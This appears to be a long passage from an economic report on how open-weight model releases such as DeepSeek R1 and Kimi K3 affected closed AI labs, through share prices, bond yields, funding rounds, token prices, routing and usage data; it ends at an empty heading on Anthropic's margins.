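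A release counts as a substitute in this model only if it is good enough for the task and the user can run it. For a large model like Kimi K3, Commey therefore measures time from when both the weights and the necessary hardware are available. Kimi K3 fell well short of the strongest US models in the simulated network attack, so it was a poor substitute for them in carrying out a long attack, and its release gave their developers little reason to relax restrictions on that ability. There was more reason to relax them on older closed models that K3 had already matched.

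## Stock, bond and funding reactions to open-weight releases

Most of the harm an open-weight release does to a closed lab is to its future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 came out, so most of the evidence on how investors judged that harm comes from the bond market and the companies around them, such as chipmakers and businesses that use AI.

### How an event study works

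An event study compares how an asset's price moved around some piece of news with how it would probably have moved without the news. For a share, researchers usually estimate the second with the "market model". They take a period before the event and fit a line that relates the share's daily return, Rᵢ, to the return on the whole market, Rₘ:

Rᵢ = α + βRₘ

β is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise or fall by 2% when the market moves by 1%. α is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and over a single day it is usually close to zero. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the one that the line predicts. Adding up the abnormal returns for all the days around the event gives the cumulative abnormal return.

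On 27 January 2025, the day of the DeepSeek sell-off, Nvidia fell by about 17% and the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell by about 3%, according to The Washington Times (2025). If Nvidia's β was 2 and its α was zero, the model predicts a fall of 2 × 3%, or 6%, and Nvidia's abnormal return is −17% − (−6%) = −11%. If β was 1.5, the abnormal return is −12.5%.

Both answers probably understate DeepSeek's effect on Nvidia. The same news pushed down both Nvidia and the Nasdaq that day, so subtracting the market's fall removes part of that effect. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the Nasdaq's value, its fall alone took 1.7 percentage points off the index. If the Nasdaq would otherwise have stayed flat, the effect on Nvidia was the full 17%. The S&P 500, a broader index, fell by only 1.46%. Using it as the market with the same β of 2 gives an abnormal return of about −14%.

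An event study can also exaggerate an effect, because it may attribute price changes to the event that were caused by other news at the same time. Measuring over more days captures slower investor reactions, but also the effects of more unrelated news.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek published R1's weights on Monday 20 January 2025, when American markets were closed. Investors had four trading days to act on the release before the sell-off on Monday 27 January. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) shows that Google searches for DeepSeek in the United States jumped on the release date, kept climbing and peaked on 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The sell-off was therefore closer in time to the peak in public attention than to the release. Investors may have needed a week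 to work out what R1 meant, or they may have been reacting to one another's alarm, and we can't tell which from the share price alone.

The Washington Times gives these falls for 27 January:

| Company or index | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy | Electrical equipment, including for data centres | Nearly 20% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Nearly 17% |
| Schneider Electric | Power and automation equipment | 9% |
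| ASML | Machines for making chips | 7% |
| Nasdaq | Index with many technology companies | Over 3% |
| S&P 500 | Index of large American companies | 1.46% |

Reports of Nvidia's loss in market value range from $560 billion in The Washington Times to $600 billion in Confino (2025), *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*. Yahoo Finance put it at $589 billion. All of them call it a record one-day loss for a single company.

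The companies in the table supply the buildings, power and chips behind closed models, but none sells access to the models themselves. Their falls therefore suggest that investors were worried about demand for hardware. Reports differ on Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time. The Washington Times says its shares dipped before recovering, while Confino lists it among the technology companies that tumbled.

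DeepSeek was said to have trained its model for about $6 million, and analysts at the bank Mizuho cited data that put its training and running costs at a hundredth of those of a recent OpenAI model. These reports of efficiency would have alarmed investors in hardware makers such as Nvidia even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. Releasing the weights made the reports easier to believe, because anyone could run the model, and made it harder for DeepSeek's rivals to keep their prices up. But the fall in Nvidia's shares can't be read as the market's estimate of what open weights cost a closed lab.

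Analysts disputed the $6 million figure immediately. Confino quotes Tristan Gerra of the bank Baird as saying that DeepSeek had built on existing research, so its costs were "not remotely comparable" to those of a model built from scratch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and couldn't say so because of American export controls. The investment bank Jefferies called the market's reaction "largely overdone". Analysts at Raymond James argued that more efficient models would spread AI to more users and end up raising demand for computing power.

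Technology shares soon resumed their rise, after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth many billions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Even so, the sellers may have had good reason in January to expect smaller chip orders, and then good reason to change their minds when the biggest customers announced larger ones.

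### Who gained from R1

If open weights lower the price of AI, the companies that buy it should gain. Zhao tested this on American companies, at first leaving out AI providers and their hardware suppliers. To measure how much each company stood to gain from generative AI, Zhao counted related keywords in its earnings calls from 2023 and 2024. The median count was zero, so the high-exposure group included every company that had used any of the keywords.

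Between 21 and 28 January, the high-exposure companies had a cumulative abnormal return about 1.2 percentage points above that of the others. Unlike the market model, Zhao's benchmark also accounts for the tendency of small companies and companies with low valuations to earn different returns from the rest. The gain was worth roughly $200 billion across the 733 high-exposure companies. AI providers and hardware suppliers, which Zhao examined separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

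The gains were larger at companies that had trouble raising money and those with more secrets to protect, such as companies with high research spending. This makes sense if buyers valued R1 because it was cheap and because they could run it on their own machines, without sending data to an outside provider. The second advantage comes from the open weights. A closed lab can match a low price but can't easily let customers keep everything in-house, so a price cut may not win back customers who want that.

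The study's main weakness is that all 733 companies went through the same week, so they aren't 733 independent tests. Any other news that favoured companies interested in technology would have lifted many of them together. Donald Trump took office on the day of R1's release and soon afterwards announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. Zhao checked some alternative explanations and found no significant difference in returns when sorting companies by how often they mentioned tariffs or the presidential election, or when looking at the days before the release. The gains also didn't reverse over the following month, as they might have if excitement alone had caused them. The draft is preliminary but is the best evidence so far that investors saw R1 as moving value from AI's suppliers to its users. It doesn't separate closed labs from chipmakers, though, so the −4.6% is not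 an estimate for closed labs.

Zhao found a larger effect in China, where ChatGPT isn't available. Zhao also asked listed Chinese companies about DeepSeek on the online platforms where they answer investors' questions. Of the 925 that replied, 23.2% had deployed it and another 31.6% planned to.

Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, studied 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China and concluded that R1 had a significant positive effect on their shares. Li fitted the market model on 120 trading days, ending 20 days before the release. But the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Li first used the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, then repeated the calculation with the CSI 1000, an index of smaller ones.

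| Trading days around the release | Abnormal return against the CSI 300 | Abnormal return against the CSI 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to +10 | +5.9% | +1.1% |
| 0 to +20 | +3.6% | −4.2% |
| −10 to +10 | +4.6% | −3.2% |

Li describes the two sets of results as consistent, but two of these three change sign. The tests also look more precise than they are, because the observations are far from independent. For the window from day 0 to day 10, Li reports 1,672 observations (152 companies times 11 days), but each company's running total on one day includes its total from the day before.

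In Li's main calculation, 38 Chinese suppliers of computing power gained 15.1% from day 0 to day 10, while 99 companies that build AI applications gained 4.9%. American hardware suppliers fell on the same news. If investors everywhere had concluded that AI would need fewer chips, the Chinese suppliers should have fallen too. Investors may have expected R1 to increase AI use in China, or expected Chinese companies to take over some of the work that export controls kept from Nvidia. In either case, a release's effect on hardware companies depends on whose hardware people expect to run the model.

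### Kimi K3, July 2026

The sell-off around Kimi K3 is harder to interpret, because chip shares were already falling when Moonshot announced the model on 16 July. On Monday 13 July, South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, fell by 8.95% and the memory-chip maker SK hynix by 15.37%, according to *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off* (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026). InternetUA reports that an index of chip companies lost about 10% that week and that K3 set off the selling, but much of the loss came before the announcement.

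The main American chip index fell by 4.29% on Thursday 16 July, leaving it more than 22% below its June high. *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, links the fall to two pieces of news. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, had reported record profits but raised its planned spending, and investors doubted that the AI boom could justify that spending. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 4.44% after reports that it had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model by months.

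Friday 17 July was the first full US trading session after the K3 announcement. If the chip index fell 10% over the week and 4.29% on Thursday, it fell about 6% over the other four sessions combined. Only one of those four sessions came after the announcement.

Choe (2026), in *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping*, writes that K3 "further shook markets" that had been under pressure for weeks. That Friday, the Nasdaq fell by 1.4% and Nvidia by 2.2%. Taipei's index fell by 6.5%, but that includes a reaction to Thursday's American losses, which came after Taipei had closed, as well as any reaction to K3. The war with Iran was also pushing up oil prices, and Netflix dropped by 7.3% after its results. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026), published that afternoon, attributes the selloff to TSMC's spending plans, investors cashing in earlier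 gains and the prospect of higher interest rates, and doesn't mention K3.

The following week was just as erratic. The KOSPI, closed on Friday for a holiday, fell by 4.46% on Monday 20 July, according to Lee Yeon-woo (2026), *KOSPI falls toward 6,500 as chip sentiment remains weak*. The next day, American chip shares rebounded sharply, and the memory-chip maker Micron gained more than 12%. On Thursday 23 July, the Nasdaq fell by 2.2% and Alphabet by 7.1%. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported these moves in coverage including 陈 (2026), *芯片股血流成河，英伟达重挫5%*. The amount Alphabet and Tesla were spending on AI had alarmed investors, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends mixed as investors focus on tech earnings* (2026).

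Moonshot released K3's weights on Monday 27 July. Nvidia fell 4.99% that day, while the S&P 500 barely moved. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip stocks drop, oil prices plunge* (2026) attributes the fall in chip shares to worries about "circular financing", in which a chipmaker invests in AI companies that use the money to buy its chips. The next day the KOSPI fell 10.84%. *'Black Tuesday'* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports that analysts cited the stock-market debut of CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker that competes with Samsung and SK hynix. Associated Press' *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 10%* (2026) also mentions expected competition from Chinese AI start-ups, which would include Moonshot.

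The earlier calculation for Nvidia can be repeated for the two K3 dates, again assuming a β of 2:

| Date | Event | Nvidia | Nasdaq | Predicted for Nvidia | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek sell-off | −17% | −3% | −6% | −11% |
| 17 July 2026 | First full US session after K3's announcement | −2.2% | −1.4% | −2.8% | +0.6% |
| 27 July 2026 | Release of K3's weights | −5.0% | −0.2% | −0.4% | −4.6% |

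On the day after the announcement, Nvidia's stock did slightly better than its assumed sensitivity to the market would predict. Its large abnormal fall came on the day Moonshot released the weights, but Moonshot had already said it would do so by the end of July. Investors therefore learned little about K3 that day, and circular financing is a more plausible cause of the fall. Alphabet and Microsoft, which both have large stakes in closed models, rose by about 2% on 27 July, which would be odd if investors had just decided that closed models were worth less.

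Because Moonshot promised the weights in advance, the eleven days between announcement and release do not cleanly separate investors' reaction to a strong new competitor from their reaction to free access. The two would be much easier to separate if a closed lab published its weights unexpectedly.

The evidence that K3 by itself moved markets is therefore weak. K3 probably added to an existing worry that the boom in AI spending would not pay off. The evidence is stronger for R1, because Nvidia's shares fell much further than the market and the reports from that day agree that R1 was the cause.

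### Less famous releases and the bond market

R1 and K3 are known partly because share prices fell, so they are weak evidence of the usual effect of a release. Zhao reports choosing DeepSeek partly because it drew a stronger market reaction than earlier open releases, which makes an effect easier to detect. That choice is sensible for testing whether investors ever react to open-weight releases, but it is a bad basis for estimating the usual size of their reaction.

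*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by the economist Daniel Björkegren, uses a much broader sample of 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. The open releases include DeepSeek's models, Meta's Llama models, Google's smaller Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Share prices did not react consistently to open releases in this sample. Among releases from 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren added the 2025 releases, the difference for the S&P 500 shrank to about zero, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. Many of the estimates were not statistically significant. They are too imprecise to rule out a small drop in technology shares after an average open release, but a drop like the one after R1 is clearly not typical.

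Björkegren's main results concern bond yields. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying the bond at today's price and holding it until it is repaid. Yields on long-term government bonds depend on what investors expect for growth, inflation and borrowing over many years, so a technology that changed the whole economy should move them. An earlier study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American yields fell around the releases of leading AI models, but nearly all of those models were closed, and Björkegren added open ones.

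The study follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it. These windows overlap a great deal. Forty-seven windows of 31 days make 1,457 days, but the whole period has only about 700 trading days, so an average day falls into two windows. To deal with this, Björkegren splits each day's change in yield, Δy, into several parts:

Δy = μ + (sum of oₛ) + (sum of cₛ) + ε

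μ is the general trend, oₛ is the average effect of being s days from an open release, cₛ is the same for a closed release, and ε is the remainder. If a day falls five days after an open release and three days before a closed one, its change includes both o₊₅ and c₋₃. The total effect of each type of release is the sum of its o or c terms.

In the simplest comparison, which ignores the overlaps, long-term yields fell by a median of about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around closed releases and rose by a median of about 10 around open ones. With the method that allows for overlaps, 30-year government bond yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points after closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 after open ones. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the two movements cancelled out.

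The difference between open and closed releases is better established than the rise in yields around open ones. Björkegren repeatedly picked dates at random and measured the median change in yields around them. Most of the rise around open releases fell within the range covering 90% of these random results. In a shorter window of five days on each side, the rise was also hard to distinguish from the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases mostly held up in such checks, though it lost statistical significance in some tests that left out a few releases.

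A model's closeness to the frontier made no detectable difference to how bond yields responded to its release. Björkegren measured closeness with scores from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and compared the nearer half of releases with the farther half. Chinese and non-Chinese open models also had similar effects. If bond investors were reacting to the pressure that open models put on closed labs' prices, the nearer models should have had a larger effect, because they limit those prices more. But bond yields are a very indirect measure of that pressure, so this is only slight evidence against the theory.

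Björkegren offers several explanations for the contrast. Open models allow many more companies to adapt AI for themselves, and if those companies borrow to do so, the extra demand for credit pushes yields up. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth, and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which would raise yields. Expecting a catastrophe would have the same effect. Expected inflation also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. The borrowing explanation would be the most relevant to closed labs, since it implies that open releases lead other companies to invest more in AI.

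The remaining possibility is coincidence. Open and closed developers may have released models when other news was moving yields in different directions. The estimates are so large that this is hard to dismiss. If each open release added 10 basis points, the 23 open releases together would have added 2.3 percentage points to long-term yields, which averaged about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024. The 24 closed releases would have subtracted 2.4 points. Those are very large effects for a list of product launches that includes several minor models. Björkegren warns that the results rest on little data, and for now it seems wiser to treat them as a puzzle than as a measurement of how open weights affect the economy.

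### Funding for private labs

While OpenAI and Anthropic were private, investors set a price for them only when they raised money or existing owners sold shares. Anthropic was raising money when R1 was released, so its valuations before and after can be roughly compared. In early January 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was in advanced talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion. On 3 March, five weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion that valued it at $300 billion, up from $157 billion in October 2024.

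R1, the most famous open-weight release to date, did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from raising more money at higher valuations. It may still have made those valuations lower than they would otherwise have been. A lab whose valuation rose from $40 billion to $60 billion, for example, might have reached $80 billion without the release. Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly, and its investors may have settled on a price before they had heard of R1. Valuations in private rounds also depend on terms that the headline figure leaves out. Part of OpenAI's $40 billion round, for example, depended on a change to its corporate structure.

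Anthropic was still able to list its shares in November 2026, after Kimi K3's release. The listing shows that investors were willing to buy into a closed lab when the best open-weight models were a few months behind. It doesn't show how much more they would have paid if the gap had been a year.

Some listed companies own closed labs, but their shares respond to too many other things to substitute for the labs' own share prices. Shares in SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, fell 5.43% on the day after K3's announcement. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) connects the fall to a rocket launch aborted the day before.

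### From share prices to a lab's incentives

Nvidia's shares can fall after an open-weight release whether the release helps or hurts closed labs. If investors conclude that training will become much cheaper, they expect Nvidia to sell less and closed labs to spend less. If they conclude instead that closed labs will have to cut their prices, they expect those labs to earn less, but Nvidia suffers only if the labs buy fewer chips and other buyers don't make up the difference. In January 2025 analysts were mostly arguing about the cost of training, so the sell-off in Nvidia's shares is better evidence about expected demand for chips than about closed labs' margins.

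Even a closed lab's own share price could be a misleading guide to its incentive to improve its model, because the price reflects the lab's total expected profit. In the earlier price-ceiling example, a release halved the lab's profit without reducing what it would gain from a better model. The lab's shares could therefore fall sharply without any change in its incentive to upgrade.

Investors affect a lab's behaviour more directly when it needs their money. A lab that raises $10 billion at a valuation of $100 billion, counting the new money, gives up 10% of the company. If an open-weight release lowers the valuation to $80 billion, the lab gives up 12.5% for the same $10 billion. Giving up more of the company for the same money makes every project more expensive, including safety work that brings in no revenue. The funding rounds of early 2025 suggest that R1 did not put OpenAI or Anthropic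 under that kind of strain.

Alphabet's share price in July 2026 is better evidence of the pressure to release models quickly. Its shares fell 4.44% the day after the Gemini delay became known, while the Nasdaq fell 1.47%. Assuming a β of 1, about three percentage points of the fall were specific to Alphabet. 金融界 reports that investors feared it was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, two closed labs. A week later, Alphabet's shares fell again after it reported heavy spending on AI. Its managers could reasonably conclude that investors dislike both late models and the spending needed to avoid delays. The pressure to release quickly came from closed competitors and would exist without open weights.

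Share prices are of little use for studying safety effort itself, since investors can't see most of what labs spend on it.

Anthropic's listing will let researchers measure how later open-weight releases affect the value of a closed lab, without using chipmakers as a substitute. Li's version of the market model requires 140 trading days of prices before an event, so it could not be applied to Anthropic for releases before around the middle of 2027. Until then, researchers could use a shorter period or compare Anthropic with similar companies, but their estimate of how its shares normally behave would be less certain.

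## Prices, usage and margins after open-weight releases

Prices and company accounts measure the pressure on closed labs more directly than chipmakers' share prices do. Developers publish price lists, marketplaces publish usage figures, and Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026 when it filed for its stock-market listing.

### List prices

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. Output tokens cost more, and price comparisons usually use the output price. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article citing Fortune, gives output prices for four models in July 2026. The table also includes two cheaper Claude models, with November prices from *Anthropic*, Sacra's company profile for investors.

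| Model | Weights | Output price per million tokens | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Closed | $50 | July and November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $20 | November 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15 | July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $10 | November 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $0.87 | July 2026 |

In July, output from Fable cost 57 times as much as output from DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August. If the rise applied to V4-Pro, its output then cost between $2 and $4, and Fable's cost 12 to 25 times as much.

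心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, an article on the Chinese site ifeng, lists earlier rises in open models' list prices, although Mozilla calls this one the first. DeepSeek raised its output price by 50% in August 2025, and Z.ai raised its prices by 67% to 100% when it launched GLM-5 in February 2026. Such rises ease some of the pressure on closed labs, because the price of the open alternative limits what they can charge. The increases may not last, because other hosts can undercut the developer.

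Open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which 心怡 notes was the standard price of Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet. By November, Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 and $10, a third less than K3's launch price.

### From price per token to cost per task

Customers want finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need and how often they fail. If a customer retries until the model succeeds, the average cost of a finished task is

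(T + H) / s

T is the cost of the tokens in one attempt, H is the cost of checking the result, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so the customer pays for tokens and checking twice.

The next table uses the output prices of Fable and GLM-5.2. The other inputs are invented, and the calculation ignores input tokens.

| | Closed model | Open model |
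|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $4.40 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | $5.00 | $1.10 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 60% |
| Cost per finished task if checking is free | $5.56 | $1.83 |
| Cost per finished task if each check costs $6 | $12.22 | $11.83 |
| Cost per finished task if each check costs $10 | $16.67 | $18.50 |

The closed model costs 11 times as much per token as the open-weight one, but only three times as much per finished task when checking is free. When each check costs $10, the closed model is cheaper per task. So a software company with automatic tests can save a lot by switching to the open-weight model, while a law firm whose lawyers read every draft may save nothing.

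A closed lab can also make its model cheaper to use without changing its list prices, and records of those prices don't show such cuts. When asked about cheap rivals in July, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to use far fewer tokens.

### Sending easy work to cheap models

Many customers no longer choose one model for everything. They use routing, which usually works like this:

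1. The customer's software splits a job into tasks, sometimes following a plan that a strong model has written.
2. A router, which can be a fixed rule or a small model, estimates how hard each task is.
3. The router sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.
4. Automatic tests or another model check the results.
5. The expensive model redoes any task that the cheap one failed.

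The legal software company Harvey uses a simpler version. It trained GLM-5.2 further on its own work and lets the model call Fable 5 when a task looks hard. Patience reports that Microsoft has released a small model for routing, and that Google's new agent chooses between Gemini and Claude based on quality and cost.

Suppose a customer that used Fable for everything starts sending 90% of its tokens to GLM-5.2. The average price per million output tokens falls from $50 to $8.96 (0.9 × $4.40 + 0.1 × $50). The customer saves 82%, and Anthropic loses 90% of its revenue from that customer but still receives 56% of what the customer now spends. A closed lab can therefore keep most of the spending in a market while losing most of the tokens and most of its earlier revenue. Vested Finance's *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* uses a similar split, between a "hard 10 percent"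 and an "easy 90 percent", as an illustration rather than a measurement.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, priced the job of building a web browser from scratch. Using only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost slightly more than $10,000, ChinaTechNews reports. Splitting the work between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own model, Composer, cost $1,339, about 87% less.

Cursor sells Composer, so it benefits from a comparison that makes the mixture look good. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of open weights, because Opus 4.8 is closed and Composer is Cursor's own product. Open weights contributed indirectly, since Cursor built Composer 2 on a Kimi model. Without a run that used only Opus 4.8, it isn't clear how much of the saving came from routing and how much from avoiding GPT-5.5. The comparison covers only one job, so the ratio may be quite different for other work.

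Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, is a clearer example of the price ceiling. It ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model through a subscription that cost $200 per employee. Anthropic then stopped customers from using subscriptions with outside agent software, and Telnyx's chief executive estimated that paying by usage would cost about $100,000 a day. In response, Telnyx moved most of the work to open-weight models from Z.ai, but kept Fable for planning and OpenAI's Sol for reviewing the results.

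### Who uses open models and who gets paid

The most detailed public usage data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many models through one account. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, processed 57% of the tokens that American companies used there in one week of July 2026. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer with the most requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks. Over August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens were open-weight.

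OpenRouter's customers are unusually likely to switch, because the service exists to make switching easy. Large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud don't appear in OpenRouter's figures. Token counts also don't measure spending, as the routing example shows.

Surveys cover more ordinary buyers and suggest that many use both kinds of model. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. In an IDC survey of 260 decision-makers at American companies with over 1,000 staff, 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, but only one in five reported extensive use. Adoption can be quick when the software makes it easy. About half the customers of Hex, a data-analysis company, added Kimi to their work within two weeks in July, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026).

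Mozilla estimated in July that open models account for a third of use but only 4% of revenue, which would mean that closed models bring in about 12 times as much revenue for the same amount of use. The Information reported in a mid-2026 headline that Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 89% of AI start-ups' revenue. These figures somewhat overstate closed labs' hold on buyers, because a company that runs an open model on its own machines pays for chips and electricity but generates no model revenue.

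Higher prices explain part of the difference, but not why customers keep paying them. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), by the economist Andrey Fradkin, uses OpenRouter data to argue that models differ in what they suit as well as in overall quality. Buyers therefore differ in which model they prefer, as well as in how much they will pay. Some prefer one model for writing code and another for something else, so a more expensive model can keep a large group of customers. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, total use grew and no other model obviously lost customers to them.

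Some quality gaps remain large. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. But when Mozilla asked developers about their difficulties with open models, more chose infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%) than poor performance (17%). Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A closed lab's price includes running the model, keeping it available and passing security audits. Buyers who switch have to do this work themselves or pay a host to do it.

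Many large buyers also avoid Chinese models. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere sells competing models to banks and defence agencies, says these customers won't use Chinese ones. In July the main model services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not offer the leading Chinese open-weight models, so companies that buy only through those suppliers could not get them. This protection for closed labs may be temporary. Fireworks now hosts Kimi K3 on American servers without keeping customers' data, and buyers who object to Chinese models could use a strong American one such as Muse Spark Open.

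People who sell and study these models disagree about how loyal customers are. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs last. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which companies have built into their software testing and compliance systems. Marty Kausas, chief executive of the customer-support company Pylon, sees "zero loyalty" and describes the market as a bloodbath. Both could be right about different customers, since replacing a model behind a support chatbot is probably much easier than replacing a tool that hundreds of engineers use every day.

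Anthropic's accounts support PitchBook's view, at least on spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, so customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. These customers may still use open models. A customer whose use of AI grew twentyfold could spend nine times as much with Anthropic and still send most of its new work elsewhere.

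### Price cuts at closed labs

Closed labs have certainly become cheaper. Whether open weights made them so is harder to establish, because most cuts also have another plausible cause.

| Date | What changed | Nearest open-weight release | Other plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% | DeepSeek R1, five months earlier | Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to o3 at a quarter of its price |
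| January to July 2026 | One vendor gave Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens | DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Closed labs were competing for the same customer |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic released a powerful lower-cost model | Kimi K3, announced eight days earlier | Anthropic had probably planned the model for months |
| July to September 2026 | Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue | Kimi K3 | OpenAI was cutting its developer prices |
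| July to November 2026 | Claude Sonnet's output price fell from $15 to $10 | Kimi K3, at $15 | OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna was gaining users |

OpenAI's price cut for o3 looks like a response to competition from another closed lab, Google. OpenAI launched o3 at a high price in April 2025, almost three months after R1 became available to download. It cut the price by 80% after Google's Gemini came close to o3's performance. The size of the cut also fits this explanation, since work that had cost $100 with o3 then cost $20, compared with about $25 with Gemini. R1 may have made OpenAI's customers more sensitive to price, but competition from Gemini is enough to explain the cut.

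Free credits are even harder to interpret. Pylon also received $65,000 in tokens from another vendor, $10,000 from one more, and months of unlimited use. Kausas didn't name the vendors. Credits still show why list prices understate competition, since a lab can limit discounts to the customers most likely to leave.

Competition is a likelier reason than falling costs for Anthropic's price cuts in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and a company short of capacity would normally raise its own prices. Its cost per token could still have fallen if more efficient models needed less computing power.

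Anthropic's price changes are consistent with pressure from open-weight models, but competition from cheap closed models could also explain them. Under the price-ceiling theory, prices should fall most for work that open models do well. Fable, which Anthropic sells for its customers' most demanding work, cost $50 in both July and November, while the price of Sonnet, meant for faster and cheaper tasks, fell by a third. But OpenAI was selling cheap closed models to the same customers, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in mid-August.

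The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business speakers at a conference said both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping them limit their bills. Complaints about AI spending began before K3. In June 2026, an early Anthropic investor told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*). One consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

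In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) analyzes 62 price observations from 2020 to 2026 and data on several thousand models. Token prices fell about 600-fold over the period. Du looked for a change in the trend with a Chow test, which measures whether separate lines before and after a chosen date fit the data better than a single line, by more than chance would explain. Separate lines fit significantly better when the data were split at May 2024 (p = 0.005), and Du concludes that competition replaced technology at that point as the main reason for falling prices.

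The date is plausible because, according to 心怡, that month DeepSeek set its price at a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's, Alibaba cut prices by 97% and Baidu made its main models free. However, the test shows that the trend changed but can't identify the cause, and the price war included closed as well as open models.

Du also measures market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal companies to nearly five. More sellers would put downward pressure on prices even if they all kept their weights private.

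A price cut may cost a lab less than it seems, because customers use more when tokens are cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. The lab in the earlier example charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 serving them, so cutting its price to $9 reduces its gross profit per million tokens from $6 to $5. Usage must rise by 20% to make up the difference, which requires an elasticity of about 2. If elasticity were just above 1, a small price cut would raise the lab's revenue but reduce its profit.

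Fradkin named how demand responds to price as the field's first open question, and warned that the response could differ between the short and the long run. He and three colleagues then estimated elasticities in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer and colleagues, December 2025). *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) takes its elasticities from that paper. The estimates predate all the 2026 releases, and demand could be more sensitive to price now that buyers have better alternatives and software that switches between models automatically.

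### Anthropic's margins

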